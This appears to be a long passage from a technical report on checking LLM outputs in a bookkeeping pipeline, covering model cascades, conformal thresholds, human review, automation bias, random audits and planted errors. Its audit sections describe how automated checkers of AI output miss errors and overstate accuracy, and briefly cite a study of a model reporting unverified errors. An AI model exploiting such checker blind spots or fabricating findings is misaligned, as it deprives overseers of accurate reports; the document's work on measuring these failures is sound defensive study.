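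| Task | False accepts: 1.5B only | 3B only | Both | Cost per answer: 1.5B only | 3B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77% | 58% | 16% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| General knowledge | 40% | 33% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The single checkers missed the target on every task, mostly by a lot. These results are consistent with the earlier proof, because each test had only 200 to 600 problems with five answers each, and the proven margin is very wide at that size. The guarantee may therefore mean little for a small business. The 3B checker's false-accept rate on the mathematics problems ranged from 20% to 58%, depending on how often the problems switched between easy and hard.

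Choosing between checkers accounts for only part of the improvement. The new method also fits a formula that combines each checker's score with the share of GPT-4o mini's other answers that agree with the one being checked. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the results to the combination. The choice of checker did adapt as intended. On the mathematics problems, the chance of picking the cheaper one fell from 55% for easy problems to 19% for hard ones. For two of the four tasks, the "strong" check was a model, GPT-4o, so some of its verdicts may be wrong.

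A bookkeeper can run every code check instead of choosing among them, because running them all costs almost nothing. The method could help decide which of two model judges to use for checking the purpose of a payment.

### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

If the bookkeeper already has a set of rows with gold labels, she can use *conformal risk control* to set a fixed threshold with a guarantee. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the rule. For each candidate threshold, the bookkeeper adds up the losses on *n* labelled examples, adds 1 and divides by *n* + 1. She then chooses the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than the target.

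Suppose the loss is 1 for a row that is both accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled rows and a target of 2%, the rule allows at most 19 accepted errors, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2%. The extra 1 counts the next, unlabelled row as an error. The chance that the next row is both accepted and wrong is then at most 2%. With fewer than 49 labelled rows, no threshold can meet this target, even if the sample contains no errors.

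The guarantee requires two assumptions. First, raising the threshold must never increase the loss on any example, which is true here because a higher threshold can only remove rows from those accepted. Second, the labelled rows and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the rows is equally likely. A new statement layout or model version breaks this second assumption. The 2% is an average over all the labelled samples the bookkeeper might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low.

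The limit applies to all rows, including escalated ones. If the system accepts only half the rows, a limit of 2% of all rows allows errors in 4% of the accepted ones. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead limits errors among the accepted outputs and asks for 90% confidence in the threshold. Kotte shows that the system can meet some targets only by holding back many outputs. If a share *q* of all outputs is wrong and the target for accepted outputs is *t*, the system must hold back at least (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of all outputs, even if its scores rank them perfectly.

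In the example, with *q* at 10% and a target of 2%, *E* must be at least 8.2%. In one of Kotte's tests, extracting names from news text, a 3B model had an average error of 42% and would have had to hold back at least 36% of its outputs to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. A 72B model would have had to hold back at least 16%. This calculation requires only an estimate of *q*, so it is worth doing before collecting labels to set a threshold.

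Kotte then tested what happens when the documents change. Thresholds set on one dataset and used on another missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases where the new data had an error rate above the target. Adjusting the threshold during use didn't prevent this, although it helped when the change was gradual. A stricter monitor that was given the right answer for every item did not certify any of the 16 cases.

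In a cascade with several stages, the stages' limits add up to the total limit, because only one stage can accept each item. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this to give each stage a share of the total. In the cost example, the *D* of 2.6% is made up of 2.0 points from errors the local check missed and 0.6 from the stronger model. Measuring the two parts separately shows which stage needs work.

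Sun and colleagues tested three-model cascades and found 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points fewer accepted errors than with a single limit for the whole system. But the limit on accepted errors in these tests was 45% of all questions, so the results are weak evidence about a target of 2%. The limit also excludes errors on questions that no stage accepts, even though the cascade still returns its most confident answer to them.

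### Choosing a model before or after it answers

A cascade runs the local model on every item. A router picks the model in advance, so it avoids the cost of the local run for every item it sends to the stronger model. In the example, a router that sent the same 12.5% of rows to the stronger model would cost 0.34 cent per row instead of 0.35. The saving is only *E* × *c*, so routing is clearly cheaper only if the local model is fairly expensive or many items go to the stronger model. Routing also saves time, because an escalated item in a cascade has to wait for two models in turn.

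The disadvantage is that a router has no output to check, so a failed balance test or an amount missing from the source can't influence its decision. However, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out, a router can choose freely among many models, while an ordinary cascade has a fixed next model.

Routers can still work well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple classifier used a small model's internal activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would succeed. On a mathematics test, sending the doubtful problems to a stronger model matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. This requires access to the small model's internals, which the bookkeeper has for an open model on the laptop.

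The savings depend heavily on the task. Elbakoury and colleagues review RouteLLM, a router trained on human preferences between answers. On a conversation test, it cut costs by a factor of 3.66 while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of the score. These results are for models that are now old.

The most systematic evidence on cascades comes from *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), which tested cascades built from eight models, using nine kinds of confidence score on five benchmarks. At the same average budget, the best two-model cascade was between 2.1 and 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The tests didn't include routers, so they don't show whether cascades or routers are better.

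The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a study in which combining routing and cascading beat either one alone. The study found that success depended mostly on how well the system could estimate the quality of an answer. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) compares six earlier systems, of which three choose a model before generation, one chooses after, and two can do either or both.

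The bookkeeper's system already combines the two, with the camera-shop payment routed in advance and the table rows in a cascade.

### Whether a third model helps

In Bouchard's tests, cascades gained little from having more than two models. Allowing three, four or five did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Longer cascades did better on the data used to set the thresholds but not on new data, which suggests that the extra thresholds partly fitted chance patterns in the original data.

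Another cause is that confidence scores reflect how hard a question is for every model, so many questions escalated for low scores are ones the next model also gets wrong. When Bouchard simulated very accurate scores that depended only on the current model's own errors, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks, but the gain disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models.

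Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of how a rule based only on low scores can go wrong. Two types of request cost the same to escalate. Escalation raises the quality of one type from 0.79 to 0.80 and of the other from 0.81 to 1.00. A rule that escalates everything below 0.80 escalates only the first type, so it gains 0.01 and misses the gain of 0.19.

Comparing a stage's cost only with the next model's can also give the wrong answer about whether to keep it. Elbakoury and colleagues describe three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 per call. The first accepts only 10% of requests, so it costs more to run than it saves in calls to the second. But if the second model's check would reject those same requests, removing the first model sends them all to the third and raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22. The only reliable test is to calculate the cost of the whole cascade with and without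 the stage.

Bouchard also derives a condition for setting several thresholds together. At the best setting, the last cent spent at each threshold yields the same gain in accuracy. If the bookkeeper finds that an extra euro spent on escalation from the laptop to the cloud model corrects ten rows, while an extra euro spent on escalation from the cloud model to a larger one corrects two, the first threshold should go up and the second should come down.

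## When should a person review an output, and how reliable is that review?

A person should review an output if they are more likely than the system to get it right, if an error would be serious or irreversible, or if the law requires it. But people also miss errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people compared values with the tables they supposedly came from. They missed 18% of misread digits and 69% of the errors they could spot only by applying a written rule.

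### Reasons to send an item to a person

Four situations call for a person:

- The highest automatic tier has failed, and the retry limit rules out another attempt.
- The source contradicts itself or lacks the answer, as with the camera-shop payment. The bookkeeper can call the bank or ask the client.
- An error would be serious or irreversible, as with a first payment to a new supplier.
- The law gives someone a right to human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand human intervention in certain fully automated decisions about them.

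High stakes and legal duties don't depend on any check, so the system can mark those items before the model runs.

### Before release, field by field, or afterwards

Requiring a person to approve each output before release suits bank transfers, but every item has to wait. A person can instead review and correct only the fields that failed a check, while the rest of the document goes through. Review after release suits outputs that someone can still correct, such as a draft ledger.

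*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", one who monitors and handles exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop". But an O'Reilly article on AI agents uses "over the loop" for a person who writes the rules and handles exceptions. Because the label alone is ambiguous, a system's documentation should state what the person sees and when.

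Reviewing individual fields can save a lot of work. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 field checks by a model on 200 applications, or 35 per application. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human review. This figure includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, so it isn't an accuracy rate. A live system would also have to identify the other 24% without knowing the right answers.

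### Learning to defer

The two-threshold rule for scores treats the person's verdict as correct. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that do not assume this. They pass an item to a person when that person is likely to do better than the model by enough to justify asking.

Let *m* be the chance that the model is right about an item and *h* the chance that the person is. Let *k* be the cost of the review and *L* the cost of an error. Keeping the model's answer has an expected cost of (1 − *m*)*L*, and asking the person has an expected cost of (1 − *h*)*L* + *k*. The system should therefore ask the person when

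*h* − *m* > *k*/*L*

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the general form for several experts, in which the system adds each expert's consultation fee to their expected loss and picks the expert with the lowest total. If the person is always right, *h* is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's, where *k* is the penalty for a rejection and *L* the penalty for a misreading.

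Suppose a review costs 40 cents and an error costs 4 euros. The person then has to be at least 10 percentage points likelier to be right:

| Item | Model right | Bookkeeper right | Difference | Ask the bookkeeper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-shop payment: business or private? | 55% | 95%, after asking the client | 40 points | Yes |
| Monthly payment to the client's brother: wages or private? | 85% | 99%, because she knows he is the client's assistant | 14 points | Yes |
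| Amount on a blurred scan | 60% | 65% | 5 points | No |
| Payee name in Greek script | 92% | 70% | −22 points | No |

A rule that sends every item below 80% confidence to the bookkeeper would include the blurred amount but miss the payment to the brother. Neither she nor the model can read the blurred amount well, so it would be better to ask for another scan or leave the row open.

Estimating *h* is the hard part. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods in *Too Much of the Same*. One uses only the model's confidence, another compares that confidence with a separate model of human errors, and the third trains the model and the deferral rule together. A small firm could start with a table of how often its bookkeeper's answers matched the gold labels for each type of item.

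Such a table assumes that the bookkeeper's accuracy doesn't depend on which items the system sends, but Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix of items can affect accuracy. They showed 226 people 150 galaxy images each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. People classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly in the 10% group, 72% in the 50% group and 62% in the 90% group. A likely reason is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers.

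Deferral can create lopsided queues like these. When the three methods deferred 10% of all scans in a set of chest X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the scans in the rare class.

### Automation bias and what reviewers miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention.

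*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a suggested amount that doesn't match the statement. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem the system didn't flag.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues is close to the bookkeeper's task. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had set the values by hand to imitate real model errors. These are the shares of errors that reviewers caught:

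| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misread or invented digits | 82% |
| Right value, wrong cell | About 77% |
| Value breaks one of the written rules | 31% |

Searching the source for a value doesn't catch one taken from the wrong cell, so human review adds the most there. Reviewers found rule-based errors much harder to catch, even though every screen showed the rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

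Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't separate mistakes caused by automation bias from those caused by the difficulty of the task. The participants were paid online workers, and a trained bookkeeper may do better.

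In the first example, the code checks stopped 40 wrong rows out of 1,000 and let 10 through. If a reviewer misses a fifth of the 40, another eight wrong rows reach the user, making 18 in total.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people review work that has already passed its checks. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent writing the code. In a third of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

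Most of them had tried to check the code:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more fixes came from other routes, including reading the code. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the defects, so the overall rate of 39% applies only to this set of tasks. Experience seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but both groups were small.

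### When errors are rare

People become worse at finding errors when they know that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in microscope images. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

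A majority vote raised the miss rate. If each reviewer independently misses 51.1% of the targets, a majority of three misses about 51.7%, and the figure keeps rising as the group grows. A vote helps only if each reviewer finds more than half of the targets.

This seems to contradict the galaxy experiment, where people did better on the rare class. One difference is that the students knew the proportions in advance, while the galaxy participants didn't and may have expected an even split. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix is uneven, but judging by the cell experiment, this could lead them to overlook the rare class.

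Epping and colleagues also tested remedies on a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Some groups also received feedback on a set of images in which half the cells were cancerous, and others on a set in which 20% were. Feedback on the half-cancerous set reduced missed cancers, as did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The bookkeeper's firm could apply this by training reviewers on a set of rows where half contain known errors.

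Neither experiment involved text or language models, but the risk is greatest when a person has to approve every output. In the first example, about 1% of the rows that passed the code checks were wrong, compared with 68% of those that failed.

### Seeing the model's answer first

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may be swayed too much by it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Pesenti and colleagues cite similar evidence that showing people the model's prediction on deferred items influenced their own judgement.

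Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) put people first in this way when collecting results from research papers. People extracted every comparison, GPT-4 checked their entries against the papers, and a person settled any disagreements. The paper describes this as a way to avoid automation bias, but the method saves little labour because people do all the extraction.

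The bookkeeper can limit the extra work to disputed fields. The software shows her the line from the statement but hides the model's amount, she types what she reads, and code compares the two. She also can't save typing by accepting the model's value, because she has to type one either way. When classifying a payment's purpose, she can choose "business" or "private" before she sees the model's label.

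### How much work a queue can take

Suppose a system processes 10,000 items a day and sends 2% of them to people. At four minutes each, these 200 items take 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, which is full-time work for roughly two reviewers. Suppose also that half of the 200 items are wrong and half are false alarms. Doubling the false alarms has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
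| Wrong items in the queue | 100 | 100 |
| Correct items in the queue | 100 | 200 |
| Work at four minutes each | 13.3 hours | 20 hours |
| Share of the queue that is wrong | 50% | 33% |
| Time per item with the same staff | 4 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

The 100 extra items contain no additional errors, but they add almost seven hours of work a day. If the reviewers keep to four minutes each, the backlog reaches 500 items after five days. If they instead approve 100 random items a day unread, about 33 wrong ones go out, each logged as approved by a person.

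The O'Reilly article describes the same process from a practitioner's point of view. As the queue grows, people stop reading and click "Approve", especially if nothing has gone badly wrong so far. The article gives no measurements, but the experiments make its argument plausible. In the coding study's interviews, participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry and after the AI had been right several times.

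There is less direct evidence on time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors once the analysis accounted for age, attitudes and other factors, but they also rejected more correct values. In the coding study, tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants found the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into fixing it. The last two studies didn't assign time limits at random, so they can't show that more time would have helped.

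The size of the queue also depends on how well the system identifies its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. At 10,000 items a day and four minutes per review, the difference would be 64 hours of review a day.

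A system therefore needs a rule for when the review queue is full, and that rule should never be to approve items automatically. Items can wait, marked "unchecked", with those whose errors could do the most harm at the front. The O'Reilly article proposes a limit on escalations, such as three an hour for each agent. An agent that exceeds the limit stops until a person has looked into the cause. The limit suits a sudden surge in escalations from one faulty rule, but it would be too strict for a system that normally escalates 200 items a day.

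### What the reviewer should see

For a disputed amount, the review screen could contain:

- the source: an image of line 12 of the statement, with the lines above and below it;
- the disputed field: the amount, with the model's value hidden until the bookkeeper has entered hers;
- the failed check: "The running balance does not match at this row";
- what no check has covered: "Nothing has tested the purpose of this payment";
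- a "can't tell" button, so that she doesn't have to guess.

The first three items save the reviewer time searching, but evidence that they improve accuracy is limited. None of the experiments above compared a screen that had them with one that didn't. Everyone in the study by Beck and colleagues saw the source table and a single disputed value, and still missed many errors. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out, and can otherwise increase it. A failed balance test meets this condition because the bookkeeper can verify it in seconds, but a model's long argument for calling a dentist's bill a business expense may not meet it.

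In the coding study, participants readily found a defect when a failed check came with a comment describing the problem. But they had to pass the checks before they could move on, so they couldn't ignore the warning. Seeing a failure also didn't seem to make them more careful for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this difference is only suggestive.

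Highlighting one field may also lead the reviewer to overlook the others, an error of omission. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what the passed checks prove and which requirements nobody has tested, but they didn't try this out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined two other kinds of help for people judging answers from a model that was usually right. One study asked them to consider arguments for both possible answers, and the other gave them structured guidance for their research. The paper concludes that giving such reviewers meaningful help is far from simple.

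### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit assessment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and how it is used. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

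The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, and it sets no limit on a reviewer's workload. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Under the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August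 2030.

A tool that turns bank statements into tables is unlikely to count as high-risk. If a lender used the same table in an AI system that decides whether the photographer gets a loan, Article 14 would probably apply to that system.

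## How can errors that pass every check be found?

Finding these errors requires information that the checks didn't use. A person can label a random sample of the accepted outputs, someone can plant errors, or a later event, such as a reminder for an unpaid invoice, can expose a mistake. The system's own statistics can't replace this information. In one experiment, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate reached 32%.

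### Why pass rates and escalation rates miss false accepts

A false accept counts as a pass, so a pass rate can't separate it from a correct output. The escalation rate has the same weakness, because it counts only the outputs that failed. Two systems can escalate equally often and deliver very different numbers of errors:

| Per 1,000 rows | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *q* | 10% | 20% |
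| False-accept rate β | 20% | 57.5% |
| False-alarm rate φ | 5% | 5% |
| Rows escalated | 125 | 125 |
| Wrong rows accepted | 20 | 115 |

Running the same check again doesn't help. Code returns the same verdict, and a model judge will probably repeat most of its mistakes.

Rajput and colleagues measured how wide the gap can get when a system also learns from its rejected outputs. As in the tests described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B answered school mathematics problems and gpt-4o-mini judged the answers. A teacher model replaced the rejected answers, and the researchers trained Qwen further on the replacements (fine-tuning) before the next round.

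In every round, the checker's estimate of the error rate among delivered answers was about 3%. The true rate, measured against known solutions, was between 14% and 32%. In a control without fine-tuning, the true rate stayed near 13%. This was a single training run, so a repeat could turn out differently, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is too large to be sampling error.

Fine-tuning on the rejected items made the small model worse. This also happened with a 1.5B model and with every teacher the researchers tried, whether or not it came from the same family. Rejected items are the hardest, and the teacher's style differs from the small model's. After enough rounds, the small model stopped following its answer format. The researchers used only a basic fine-tuning method, so a better one might still work.

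Since no real model improved, Rajput and colleagues simulated a training loop in which the model does improve. In the simulation, the checker accepts everything in a region that covers 70% of the inputs. The true error rate fell from 33% to 24.9% and then levelled off, while the checker's estimate of it was 4.6%. Errors that the checker accepts never become training examples, so the model improves on them only by luck. Auditing 40% of the items at random and training on the results lowered the final error rate only to 22%. These figures follow from the assumed region and don't predict the size of the effect in a real system.

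### Auditing a random sample

The audits in the simulation supplied training examples, which takes far more labels than measuring an error rate. To measure the rate, the bookkeeper draws a random sample of the rows that passed every check, and someone finds the right values from the statement and the client's receipts without seeing the model's values. The random strong checks in the threshold algorithm serve the same purpose.

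If 300 audited rows contain no errors, the bookkeeper can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For *n* rows without an error, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n* (the *rule of three*), so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 error-free rows. Finding one error in 300 rows raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

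An overall bound can hide a bad result for one kind of item or one field. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If the 300 rows include 30 refunds, the bound for refunds is about 10%. Amounts and dates already have strong checks, so most of the auditor's time should go to the purpose field, which has none.

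The rule also assumes that the rows are independent. One misread page can cause errors in 48 rows, so 300 rows from 300 statements are much better evidence than 300 rows from seven statements.

A model judge can extend a small audit, but only after someone has measured its errors. A judge passes a share *A* = (1 − *q*)(1 − φ) + *q*β of all outputs. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 − φ − *A*) / (1 − φ − β)

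Suppose a judge passes 90% of the rows, rejects 5% of the correct ones (φ) and passes 20% of the wrong ones (β). The error rate across all rows is then 6.7%. If β is really 40%, the same pass rate means an error rate of 9.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of correction and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in the measured rates.

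The correction rarely saves human work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a random audit on multiple-choice questions. Under ideal conditions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings. On questions that included images, it did so for none.

### Auditing suspicious items without biasing the estimate

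Auditors usually prefer to look where they expect errors, such as new payees or rows with a low confidence score. This finds more errors per hour, but the share of wrong rows in such a sample isn't the share in the whole ledger. Weighting corrects this if the auditor also samples the other rows:

| | Suspicious rows | Other rows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted rows | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Audited at random | 200 | 100 |
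| Errors found | 10 | 1 |
| Rows that each audited row represents | 5 | 90 |
| Estimated errors | 50 | 90 |

The estimate is 140 errors in 10,000 rows, or 1.4%. Without weights, it would be 11/300, or 3.7%. An auditor who looked only at suspicious rows would report 5% and miss the estimated 90 errors elsewhere. The figure of 90 is extrapolated from a single error found, so the next step would be to audit more ordinary rows.

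*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which examines a cybersecurity benchmark, applied such weights to a check of its own labels. Reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels, with extra samples from the categories most likely to contain errors, and found two errors. The unweighted error rate is 2.2%. Both errors came from one category, in which reviewers had checked 25 of 149 labels, so the weighted rate is 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%. The paper doesn't treat this as an upper limit, because categories where reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

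Selective sampling can also make a check look worse than it is. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in model answers, and a second model judged whether the flags were right. In one test condition, the second model judged 67% of the flags to be right in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a representative sample.

Weighting fails if some items have no chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this in its daily audits. The company samples risky posts more often but gives every post some chance of selection, then weights each sampled post by 1 divided by its selection probability. These samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. A language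 model, whose labels people check, labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, so one sample is large enough to compare many segments.

A confidence score can define the groups even if it is badly calibrated, because each group's weight depends only on its size. But the error of the estimate depends on how the labels are divided among the groups. When Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points if larger groups got proportionally more labels, and 4.6 if every group got the same number.

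An auditor who improvises, using each discovery to guess the next weak spot, can't calculate weights. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that such a search can prove that a weakness exists but can't estimate the average error rate. A search that finds no weakness doesn't certify the system either.

### Planting errors to measure β

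After the code checks, the bookkeeper would have to label about 7,300 rows to find 78 natural errors. Planting 78 errors is much quicker. She copies rows she knows are right, changes a value in each copy, runs the copies through every check and counts how many pass. The copies must never enter the real accounts.

β should be measured for each type of error. Suppose the checks miss 2 of 50 planted wrong amounts and 45 of 50 planted wrong purposes. The overall figure is 47%, but it depends on the even split. If nine in ten real errors are wrong purposes, β is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 90%, or about 81%.

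Some types of error can escape review completely. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend.

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that code caught all 27 planted defects, but warns that this measures "detector triggering, not population sensitivity". A random audit is still necessary to find new types of error, which can then be added to the next planted set.

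The method is less suited to measuring φ, because the original text may contain real errors too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors of five types and counted every other finding as a false alarm, including any that identified a real error. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model reported six errors in a paper, none of them planted, and no expert checked whether they were genuine.

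### Comparing with real outcomes

Some errors surface later without an audit. For example, a supplier may ask about an invoice that the ledger shows as paid, or a tax adviser may reclassify the camera at the end of the year. If the log records which checks each row passed, the bookkeeper can see which checks missed the error and add it to the set of planted errors.

An outcome can help find errors only if it is independent of the output. If the year-end accounts copy the model's table, their agreement with it is no evidence that the table is correct. A settled account is good evidence about one row, but the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the error rate, because many errors never cause a complaint and the complaints that do come may take months. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured rate of violations.

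### When β changes but the checks stay the same

An audit describes the system as it was at the time. Afterwards, β can change even if every rule still runs, which is a form of *drift*.

Suppose 1,000 rows contain 100 errors and the checks catch 80 of them. The bank then adds a second date column, and the model copies the wrong date in 50 rows it would previously have got right. The wrong dates are all in March and on the correct line of the statement, so they pass even row matching. β, the share of errors that the checks miss, rises from 20% to 47% (70 of 150), while the number of escalations stays the same.

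A new model version or a changed schema can have a similar effect. A better model's errors are often harder to detect, and if someone allows `null` for the payee but forgets the rule that sends nulls to a person, missing names begin to pass. Loosening a tolerance even slightly can also let more errors through. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automatic tests for research claims, tried 24 planted faults at several tolerances. The checker missed 12 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 18 at 0.02.

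The amount of work per call can also affect how many errors a model finds. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, a model was reasonably good at finding planted faults in batches of 1 to 10 documents, but its detection rate fell sharply in batches of 48.

After any known change, the bookkeeper should rerun the planted errors and a fixed set of gold-labelled statements, and restart the count of audited rows. Pinterest tests every update of its labelling model against expert labels and uses a fixed model version where it can. It also needs to renew its gold sets regularly, because the content changes.

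A small continuous audit is the only protection against unannounced changes, and it works slowly. If the error rate among accepted rows jumps from 1% to 5%, an audit of 20 rows a week has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. The chance was 18% at the old rate, so a single error doesn't prove that the rate has changed.

### Demoting a task quickly and promoting it slowly

Audit results can also determine how much supervision a task gets. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a rule for AI agents under which supervision changes faster after failures than after successes. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has no formal standing there.

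Under the draft's rule, one failed check immediately raises the required level of assurance by one step, for example from acting alone to asking a person for confirmation. A pass rate below a lower threshold also raises the level. The level can fall only after the pass rate has stayed above an upper threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles, and a pass rate between the two thresholds leaves it unchanged. The reasoning is that a missed safety problem usually does more harm than some unnecessary supervision.

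Zagarella's draft bases a task's level of supervision on the pass rate of the system's own checks, which can't reveal wrong outputs that those checks accepted. A check that accepted everything would have a perfect pass rate, so its task would get the least supervision. The draft protects the records against tampering and confirms that each check used the current specification, but an authentic record can still list a wrong output as having passed.

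The rule can also be too strict when rows come in batches. If φ is 2%, a correct statement of 48 rows has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, so the rule would demote the task after most such statements.

The bookkeeper can keep the asymmetry and use audit results instead:

| Level | What a person reviews | Move to more review | Move to less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every row | – | 300 reviewed rows without an error, and β acceptable for each planted type |
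| 2 | Failed rows and 20% of accepted rows | One serious error, or any change of model, schema or layout | Another 300 audited rows without an error, and a new planted test |
| 3 | Failed rows and 2% of accepted rows | The same | – |

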